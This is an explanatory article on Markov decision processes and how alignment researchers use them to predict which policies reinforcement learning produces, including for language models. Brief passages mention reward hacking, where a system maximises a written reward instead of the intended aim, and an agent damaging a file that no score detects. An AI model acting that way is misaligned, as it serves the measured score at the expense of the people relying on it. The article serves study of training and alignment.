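# Markov Decision Process Models of Which Policies Training Selects

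## What is a Markov decision process, and how does it model training?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task that involves a series of choices, where each choice affects what comes next. The model lists the situations that can arise (states), the options available in them (actions), the chances of moving from one situation to another and, usually, a number that scores each step (the reward). MDPs are the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, also use MDPs to investigate what behaviour a training process will produce, including in situations that training never covered. When an MDP is small enough to solve by hand, they can prove claims about that behaviour.

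### Origins

MDPs come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations well. Richard Bellman introduced them in 1957, alongside his work on dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long decision problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions. One early application was catalogue mailing at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck. Howard (2002), who worked on it, recalls a model with about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward for each transition was its profit minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. A mailing also affected which states came later, so the policy with the highest expected profit in the current season was not the best one. Howard puts the predicted gain at a few per cent of the catalogue operation's profitability, or several million dollars a year.

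The Sears analysts could work out the transition probabilities from customer records. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with tasks where those probabilities are unknown and the learner must learn only from its own experience. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chris Watkins introduced and popularised the use of MDPs as the mathematical basis for such learning in 1989.

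Alignment theorists adopted the models from reinforcement learning, along with a worry about what happens when a learner succeeds. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes reward hacking, in which a system maximises the reward its user wrote down but not what the user wanted. His example is Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because its reward counts only paper clips. Howard wanted to find the best policy for a given reward, whereas alignment theorists take the training task as given and ask which policy it will produce.

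### The parts of the model

Suppose five cells in a row are numbered 1 to 5 from the left. An agent (whatever makes the choices) starts in cell 3 and can move left or right. Cell 1 contains cheese, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving right in cell 5 leaves the agent where it is.

Definitions of an MDP divide it into parts in slightly different ways. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses six parts, $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma, \rho)$, and the row of cells has all six.

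| Part | Symbol | What it specifies | In the five-cell task |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | Every situation that can arise | Cells 1 to 5 |
| Actions | $A$ | The available options | Left and right |
| Initial state distribution | $\rho(s)$ | The probability that an episode begins in state $s$ | Cell 3, with probability 1 |
| Transition function | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | The probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$ | One cell in the chosen direction, with certainty, except that right in cell 5 stays put |
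| Reward function | $r(s, a)$ | The number received for action $a$ in state $s$ | 1 for going left in cell 2, and 0 otherwise |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much a reward loses in weight with each step of delay | 0.9 |

An episode is one run of the task. It starts in a state drawn from the initial state distribution. The agent picks an action, the transition function and reward function give the next state and the reward, and this repeats until the agent reaches a terminal state. Murphy treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with reward 0. Cell 1 is such a state, so the formulas below can run over infinitely many steps even though the episode is over.

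Some definitions make the reward depend on the next state as well, written $r(s, a, s')$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different work from Murphy's with the same short title, treats the two forms as interchangeable. Averaging the longer form over the possible next states gives the shorter one. In the row of cells, each action has only one possible next state, so no averaging is needed.

The name "Markov" refers to a restriction on the transition function. The probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier:

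$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t).$$

This is the Markov property, and whether a task has it depends on what the state includes. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, points out that chess fits the model if a state is a board position, but only without the rules against endless repetition, which depend on earlier moves. The standard solution is to include the relevant history in the state, which creates many more states.

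In a partially observable MDP, the agent observes only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it. The best action can then depend on the whole history of observations and actions, so a good policy needs that history or a summary of it. This makes finding the best policy much harder.

### Scoring a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. "Always go left" is a policy for the five cells, and so is "toss a coin in every cell". A policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state.

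The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of the discount factor:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

An agent that always goes left moves from cell 3 to cell 2 and receives no reward, then moves from cell 2 to cell 1 and receives a reward of 1. The reward comes on the second step, so it is discounted once, and the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. An agent that always goes right reaches the far wall and stays there, and its return is 0.

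Start states, actions and transitions can all involve chance, so theorists compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all the episodes that could happen:

$$V^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 \sim \rho,\ \pi\right].$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The expected return of the coin-tossing policy is about 0.47. It eventually reaches the cheese, but usually late.

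As Murphy explains, the discount factor keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours early rewards over late ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at each step, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an expected length of about ten steps. A discount factor of 0 makes the criterion myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. Every policy in the five-cell task would then have a return of 0 from cell 3, because no action there brings an immediate reward. Going left would be better than going right only in cell 2. The discount factor is therefore part of the task's objective, and changing it can change which policies are optimal.

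Return compresses a policy's behaviour into one number. The visitation distribution keeps more of the detail, because it records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) has the usual formula:

$$d^{\pi}(s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

This is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, averaged over all steps, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. Under "always go left", cell 3 has weight 0.1, cell 2 has 0.09 and the terminal cell 1 has the remaining 0.81. Cells 4 and 5 have weight 0 because the agent never goes there.

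Expected return follows directly from these weights. Multiply each reward by the weight of the state and action that earn it, add up the results, and undo the scaling:

$$V^{\pi}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \sum_{s, a} d^{\pi}(s, a)\, r(s, a).$$

In the example, the only nonzero term is for going left in cell 2, which has weight 0.09 and reward 1, so the return is $0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9$, as before. The formula also shows that a policy's choices in states with weight 0, which it never visits, don't affect its return. Two policies that differ only in states that neither visits therefore have the same return.

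This happens even in a task as small as the five cells. The agent chooses between two actions in each of four cells, so there are 16 deterministic policies. Starting from cell 3, the four policies that go left in cells 2 and 3 return 0.9, whatever they do in cells 4 and 5, and the other 12 return 0. Agarwal and colleagues cite a classical theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus that a finite MDP has at least one policy that is optimal from every start state. Here that policy is "always go left", but three other policies have the same return from cell 3.

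Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible in the same environment:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho).$$

A regret of 0 means that the policy is optimal for the given initial state distribution. (The formula above gives the regret of one fixed policy. Murphy notes that much of reinforcement learning uses "regret" for the total shortfall that builds up during learning.) Both terms in the formula depend on where episodes start, so the same policy can have no regret under one initial state distribution and a lot under another. The table compares the original start in cell 3 with a start that is equally likely to be in cell 2, 3, 4 or 5.

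| Policy | Expected return from cell 3 | Regret from cell 3 | Expected return from a random cell | Regret from a random cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Left in cells 2 and 3, right in cells 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Coin toss everywhere | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 |

The policies in the top two rows do equally well when the agent starts in cell 3. When it starts in a random cell, the second policy does barely better than tossing a coin, because it never reaches the cheese from cell 4 or 5.

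### Training as a map from a task to a policy

Nothing in the definitions above involves learning. To bring it in, let the policy depend on adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. In a modern system these are the weights of a neural network that takes in a state and puts out action probabilities. Murphy describes a learning algorithm as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that turns old parameters and new experience into new parameters. For an MDP this becomes

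$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, s_t, a_t, r_t).$$

Training repeats this update over many episodes, and the whole process maps a task to a trained policy. The policy also depends on the algorithm, the starting parameters and random events during training, so the same task can yield different policies on different runs.

The training reward $r_t$ is the number that the training process computes and uses to update the policy. In the formula, the learning algorithm receives this reward, while the policy receives only the state. An MDP with a reward function therefore specifies what training reinforces, but not what goal, if any, the trained policy will act as if it pursues.

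Once training is a map, it becomes easier to separate three questions that arguments about trained systems often run together.

*Which policies have the highest return?* The answer depends only on the MDP, not on the learning algorithm. In the five-cell example, the highest-return policies are the four deterministic policies above and every policy that goes left in cells 2 and 3 and acts at random in cells 4 and 5. Most theorems about MDPs concern questions of this kind. They predict the result of training only if we also assume that training reaches the highest return, or close to it.

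*Which policy does a given algorithm find?* Training does not always find the policy with the highest return. Agarwal and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions followed by higher return. One of their examples is a chain of states much like the row of cells, but longer and with its only reward at the far end. The best policy is simply to keep moving toward the reward, but the gradient, which the algorithm follows to increase return, can become vanishingly small, and learning can then stall far from that policy. When several policies share the highest return, the MDP does not determine which of them training ends at, so the outcome depends on the algorithm, the network or the starting point.

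The policy's behaviour in states that training never visited depends largely on how the computer stores the policy. Plaat contrasts a lookup table, which has a separate entry for every state, with a neural network, which has far fewer parameters than there are states and has to generalise. If training never visits cell 5, an ordinary lookup table keeps its initial entry for that cell. In a network, the same weights help determine the action in every cell, so an update made in cell 3 can also change what the policy does in cell 5.

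A learner can visit states during training that its finished policy never visits. It usually tries some actions at random early on, so in a row of five cells it would soon wander into cells 4 and 5 and could learn to turn back. Large tasks have far too many states for a learner to visit them all this way.

New situations can also differ from training in more than the agent's position. Murphy separates generalising across the states of one MDP from generalising across different MDPs, as when a video game builds a new level for every episode. Suppose the cheese could be in any cell and the state included its location. A task that leaves such features open is called an underspecified MDP. "Always go left" and "go to the cheese" would then be different policies, but they would take the same actions and earn the same 0.9 as long as training kept the cheese in cell 1. If the cheese were in cell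 5 instead, an agent starting from cell 3 would still earn 0.9 by going to the cheese but would earn 0 by always going left.

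## Can every task be written as a Markov decision process with a reward?

The obvious reward for the five-cell task was 1 for reaching the cheese. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable reward exists for any task. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Arguments about training often rely on this hypothesis, because they describe both the designer's aims and the trained policy's aims as reward functions. If some aims have no reward function, those arguments leave them out.

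### Three notions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by separating the task from the reward. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward function. The states, actions, transitions, start state and discount factor are fixed. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present step and not on earlier ones. Alice can define her task in three ways:

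- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each deterministic policy is either acceptable or not. A reward captures the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and no others are.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others. A reward captures the task if the expected returns from the start state follow her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, so Alice can rank particular ways of reaching a goal. A reward captures the task if the returns of the trajectories follow her ranking.

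The orderings can specify more than which policy is best. In a grid with a goal and a fire, an ordering can specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, which "reach the goal quickly" does not.

For each of the three notions, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Suppose an agent starts in room A. Rooms A and B each have a left and a right button, and pressing either one takes the agent to the other room. The task is to press the same button in both rooms, no matter which. LR denotes the policy that presses left in A and right in B. The acceptable policies are LL and RR.

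The agent is in A on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in B on the steps between. A policy that presses $x$ in A and $y$ in B therefore has the return

$$V(xy) = \frac{r(A, x) + \gamma\, r(B, y)}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

One term depends only on the button in A and the other only on the button in B, so

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).$$

If LL and RR are both optimal, with return $V^*$, the returns of the two mixed policies must also add up to $2V^*$. Neither return can exceed $V^*$, so both equal it, and any reward that makes the two uniform policies optimal makes the mixed ones optimal too. No reward meets a looser criterion either, under which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one, because the left side of the equation would then have to be larger than the right.

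The fixed alternation keeps the algebra short, but the result holds without it. An optimal policy must take an optimal action in every state it visits, since otherwise a better action there would raise its return. If LL and RR are both optimal and both visit the two rooms, then both buttons are optimal in both rooms, and any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy. Abel and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. They also show that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't make that task expressible with a reward. The same equation rules out the matching order on two-step trajectories, so the example covers all three notions of a task.

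The other example task cannot be expressed with a reward because it calls for a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, where no reward can affect the return.

Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as if every finite environment contained a set of policies that no reward can express. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set.

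Still, such tasks are not rare. Because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, a requirement such as "LL must beat LR" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran this test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

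If Alice would accept either LL or RR, she can reward left in both rooms and get LL. She has a problem if she wants the reward to treat LL and RR as equally good, or to rank behaviour that falls short of the best. The ranking matters because training often stops before it reaches the best policy. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them, so a reward that captures the task in training may fail to capture it elsewhere.

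### When a reward suffices

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, it always produces the higher-ranked distribution.

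Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** the ranking covers every pair of options, though it may rank them equal.
- **Transitivity:** the ranking has no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

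Together these conditions guarantee a utility $u(h)$ for each history, such that the ranking follows expected utility. We can turn this utility into a reward by rewarding each step by the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward can depend on the whole history, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two histories, $h$ and $h'$. The difference in their utilities must shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step:

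$$u(t \cdot h) - u(t \cdot h') = \gamma(t)\,[u(h) - u(h')].$$

Now let $h'$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the single step $t$. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h).$$

This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this form exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

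The two-room task violates the fifth condition. Left is the better button in B after pressing left in A, but the worse one after pressing right in A. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it. The example with the unreachable state fails instead because policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so no ranking of histories can separate them.

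Some ordinary aims violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings, subject to a limit on the expected number of accidents. A reckless strategy that breaks the limit ranks below a cautious one. But if each is mixed half and half with a third, very safe strategy, the reckless mixture may meet the limit and earn more than the cautious mixture, which reverses the ranking. Bowling and colleagues construct a small example of this, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the goals of living things often have this form because they set minimum requirements. Such aims can be considered irrational or treated as evidence against the reward hypothesis. The theorem doesn't settle which view is right, but it identifies independence as the condition they disagree about.

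### Enlarging the state

The usual reply to the two-room example is that its states leave out something relevant. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves such cases by constructing new states. If the state in the two-room example includes the last button pressed, the reward can be 1 whenever the next press matches it. LL and RR then earn 1 on every step after the first, while LR and RL earn nothing. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, automates the construction. The designer writes the reward as a logical formula about past events, and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state.

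However, adding memory to the state makes learning harder. Remembering which of two buttons was pressed roughly doubles the number of states, and remembering ten presses multiplies it by about a thousand. Yuan and Xie (2026) demonstrate this in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* with a combination lock that has ten positions and two actions, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a similar network given the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

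A larger state space also makes the trained policy harder to predict, because training leaves more states unvisited. When the state is the entire history, these include every history that did not occur in training.

### Language model training as an MDP

Language models are an extreme case of using the history as the state. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to describe this later stage as an MDP, shown in the first column below. The other two columns show common alternatives.

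| | Each token is an action | The whole answer is one action | Each turn of a tool-using agent is an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt | The instructions and all outputs and tool results so far |
| Initial state distribution | The prompts used in training | The prompts used in training | The tasks used in training |
| Transition | The new token joins the text | The episode ends | The tool or environment responds, often unpredictably |
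| Reward | Usually 0 until the last token | One score | A score at the end, sometimes with others along the way |
| Main omission | Anything that happens after the answer | Choices made partway through the answer | Facts about the world that the tools don't reveal |

The score can come from a model trained on human comparisons of answers, an automatic check such as a software test, or another language model acting as a judge. It may not reward what the developers want. The discount factor is commonly 1, which works because every answer has a finite length.

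The two-room problem disappears when each token is an action. "Use British or American spelling, but don't mix them" has the same form as "press the same button in both rooms", and a score for the finished text can capture it. Aims that concern many answers together remain a problem. Suppose developers want a model to imitate a fair coin. The expected return of answering "heads" half the time is the average of the returns for "heads" and "tails", so if the even mixture is optimal, always answering "heads" is optimal too.

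Using history as the state can also hurt a language model's performance. Yuan and Xie trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, giving it either its past moves or the current board. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it solved 76% of test cases with the board and about 2% with the moves. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, it solved 75% and less than 1%. A version given both solved 57% and 44%, so adding the history made it worse than using the board alone. However, the researchers made the models answer with only a move. Models that can reason in writing often keep track of the board themselves, which would probably narrow the gap.

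Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses the token-by-token model to study how stable optimal policies are when the reward changes. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that treating each token as a step adds little, because the model reduces to a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner sees a context, picks an option and receives a reward. Here the context is the prompt and the option is a whole answer, since nothing outside the language model happens between tokens and the reward comes only at the end.

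With a discount factor of 1 and a single final reward, every policy has the same expected return in both versions, so they agree on which policies score well. They can still differ as models of learning. Samineni and colleagues examine GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer equal credit or blame. In the variant they study, a wrong answer's penalty is divided by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives less blame than each token in a short one. They attribute the growth of answers during training mainly to this rule, rather than to better reasoning. A model that treats the whole answer as a single action can't represent this effect, because it has no tokens to divide the blame among.

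When a model uses tools, its environment can respond to what it writes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe tool use as a partially observable MDP, because a search result or an error message reveals only part of the situation. A natural unit of action is then everything the model writes before the environment responds. *Let It Flow* (2025) divides the text at each tool call because most tokens have no effect outside the model. The interaction history serves as the state, since the true state is hidden. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach and ends an episode when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or room for text. If the agent damages a file and no later tool result or score reflects it, the damage affects neither this state nor the return.

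Some features of real training fall outside all three versions. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage. Yuan and Xie give the usual objective. Write $G$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability of that trajectory under the policy, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then aims to maximise

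$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,G - \beta\,(\ln \pi(\tau) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))\,\big].$$

The penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so no fixed reward for states and actions can replace it. It can also change which policies are optimal. If "heads" and "tails" earn the same reward and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the only optimal policy is to choose each with probability one half.

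The models also assume a fixed reward function, but human judgements shift. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people's preferences can change as they label many examples in a row, although the training treats the labels as independent. An MDP also doesn't include the network's starting weights, which in a language model hold the results of all its earlier training.

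## When several policies earn the same return, which one does training produce?

When every episode of the five-cell task starts in cell 3, four deterministic policies tie for the highest return. They differ only in cells 4 and 5, which they never reach. If the reward stays the same but episodes are equally likely to start in any of cells 2 to 5, only "always go left" is optimal.

A single start state can also rule out the other three policies, because the start state determines which states a policy visits. The shortest route from cell 5 to the cheese passes through all the other cells, so "always go left" is again the only optimal deterministic policy.

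### Return depends only on visited states

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ there and following $\pi$ afterwards. A star marks the same quantities for a policy that is optimal from every state. The performance difference lemma, a standard result that Agarwal and colleagues use throughout their analysis, then gives the regret as

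$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

The bracket is the return a policy loses by choosing action $a$ in state $s$, even if it acts perfectly from then on. For example, going right in cell 5 wastes a step and lowers the best available return from 0.729 to 0.656. The formula multiplies each loss by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so a mistake in a state with weight 0 doesn't lower the policy's return.

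Policies can also earn the same return while acting differently in states they do visit. If there were cheese at both ends of the row, going left and going right from cell 3 would be equally good. Language model training has many ties like this, because a question can have thousands of correct answers that all get the same score.

### How policy gradient methods weight states

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases expected return fastest. That direction is

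$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\ a \sim \pi}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in the parameters that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The method makes such a change for every action the policy might take, in proportion to the return that follows. It averages these changes over the states the current policy visits, so other states contribute nothing.

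The weighting is easiest to see when the policy is a table with one number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. This is called a softmax policy. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\rho)}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^{\pi}(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The table below applies the formula to the five cells, with every episode starting in cell 3. One policy tosses a coin in every cell. The other goes left 99% of the time in cells 2 and 3 but still tosses a coin in cells 4 and 5.

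| Cell | Coin toss: weight of cell | Coin toss: push towards left | Mostly left: weight of cell | Mostly left: push towards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.136 | 0.090 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.101 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.066 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.122 | 0.017 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

For the second policy, the push is small in every cell. This is because the agent has little left to learn in cells 2 and 3, and hardly ever visits cells 4 and 5, where it still has plenty to learn. Agarwal and colleagues point out more generally that a small gradient can mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could improve.

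The trained policy's behavior in cells 4 and 5 therefore depends on its history. A learner that starts by choosing left or right with equal probability can learn to turn back in those cells before it stops visiting them. A learner that already goes left in cell 3 gets less than one-fiftieth as much push from training in cells 4 and 5. Language models are closer to the second case, since they already strongly favor some actions before reinforcement learning begins.

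### Why it helps to start from many states

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of start states in training and $\rho$ the distribution on which we will judge the policy. Agarwal and colleagues measure the gap between them with the distribution mismatch coefficient,

$$D = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The coefficient compares how often an optimal policy would visit each state, starting from $\rho$, with how often training starts there. It is large if some state matters for good performance but training rarely starts in it.

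$D$ enters the theory because regret and the gradient weight states differently. The regret under $\rho$ is at most the sum of the improvements still available in each state, weighted by how often an optimal policy visits that state, while the gradient depends on the same improvements weighted by how often the current policy visits it. A large improvement in a state that the current policy rarely visits adds almost nothing to the gradient, so learning can stall while regret is still high. $D$ limits how much the two weightings can differ. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent finds a policy with regret at most $\epsilon$ within a number of updates proportional to $D^2/\epsilon^2$.

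Suppose we judge the policy from cell 5 and leave out cell 1, where there is no choice to make. If training starts are spread evenly over cells 2 to 5, the coefficient is $0.1/0.25 = 0.4$. If 97% of episodes start in cell 3 and 1% in each of the others, it is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, and the guaranteed number of updates is 625 times higher than with the even spread. If no episode starts in cell 5, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that an even spread over all states keeps this kind of mismatch below the number of states.

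An infinite coefficient doesn't mean training will fail. A learner that always starts in cell 3 finds the cheese easily, because it reaches cell 2 by moving there. The guarantee matters more in tasks like the long chain of states with one distant reward, where a learner that always starts in the same state may almost never reach the reward.

For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best possible return from every state if training sometimes starts in each state. They leave open whether this holds without that condition, which few real tasks meet. For instance, the prompts used to train a language model are a tiny fraction of those that users might write.

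Another way to reduce the dependence on start states is to change the algorithm. The natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's behaviour. For a softmax table, this cancels the visitation weight exactly, leaving the update

$$\theta_{s,a} \leftarrow \theta_{s,a} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For the "mostly left" policy above, the advantage of going left is about 0.168 in cell 4 and 0.003 in cell 3, so the natural gradient changes cell 4 more. Two algorithms can thus start from the same policy, train on the same task and leave behind different behaviour in cells 4 and 5. However, the calculation assumes exact advantages. A real learner has to estimate them from experience, so it still needs to visit those cells.

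### Generalising to unseen start states

When states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, training in one state also changes behaviour in others. The algorithm's implicit bias then determines which of the policies with equal return training produces.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for a standard control engineering problem. The state $x$ is a list of numbers, and the policy is a matrix $K$ that gives the action $u = Kx$. The next state is $Ax + Bu$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Training minimizes the sum of the state's squared distances from zero over $H$ steps, with no penalty on actions. Actions can push the state in any direction, so the best policy brings it to zero in one step. If the starting states used in training don't span the state space, infinitely many matrices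 $K$ do this from those states but choose different actions elsewhere.

The smallest case has two numbers that swap places at each step unless the controller intervenes, so $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and then $(1, 0)$ again. Suppose $B$ is the identity matrix, each episode lasts two steps, and every one starts at $(1, 0)$. The controller begins at $K = 0$, so it does nothing at first. With a step size of 1/4, one gradient update gives

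$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This controller sends $(1, 0)$ straight to zero, which is optimal, so training stops. From $(0, 1)$, it moves the state to $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, whereas without control the state would move to $(1, 0)$. No episode started at $(0, 1)$, but the controller learned half of the right correction there because the first, uncontrolled episode passed through it.

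If the numbers stay in place instead of swapping, an episode that starts at $(1, 0)$ never reaches $(0, 1)$, and the trained controller outputs zero there. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, the controller outputs zero at any state perpendicular to every state it visited in training. It therefore can't extrapolate without exploration.

They measure extrapolation by how far the controller leaves new starts from zero after one step, compared with a controller that is perfect on the training starts but does nothing in the other directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation. In the generalised version of the swapping system, $D$ numbers rotate through $D$ positions. (Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, not the mismatch coefficient.) The ratio is at most

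$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}.$$

In five dimensions, this limit is 0.64 for five-step episodes and 0.026 for 45-step episodes. Longer episodes help because the early, uncontrolled runs pass through each position more often.

For random systems, Razin and colleagues prove that the first update helps extrapolation on average and, if the state has enough dimensions, with high probability. The proof requires very small step sizes and doesn't cover later updates. In their experiments, which used five dimensions, five steps and 20 runs per system, controllers extrapolated substantially but imperfectly in the rotating and random systems, and not at all in the system that stays put.

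The result also limits what we can infer from supervised learning. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest parameters. Here, the optimal controller with the smallest parameters does nothing in new directions, but policy gradient finds a different one in the rotating system. If we assumed that training favours the "simplest" parameters, we would therefore predict the wrong controller.

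Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to steer a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both systems fall during early training. The trained networks worked almost perfectly from starting positions lower than those used in training. The researchers showed that other solutions were possible by changing the training objective, which produced networks that did well from the training positions but failed from the new ones.

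These conditions are favourable because the researchers calculated the gradients from known equations of motion instead of estimating them by trial and error. They note that reinforcement learning in practice often extrapolates poorly to new starting states.

### Staying close to the starting policy

A language model usually begins reinforcement learning with some probability of giving many different correct answers. Recent work suggests that training tends to pick a policy close to the one it started from. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

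$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is 0 if the two policies give every answer $y$ the same probability and grows as they move apart.

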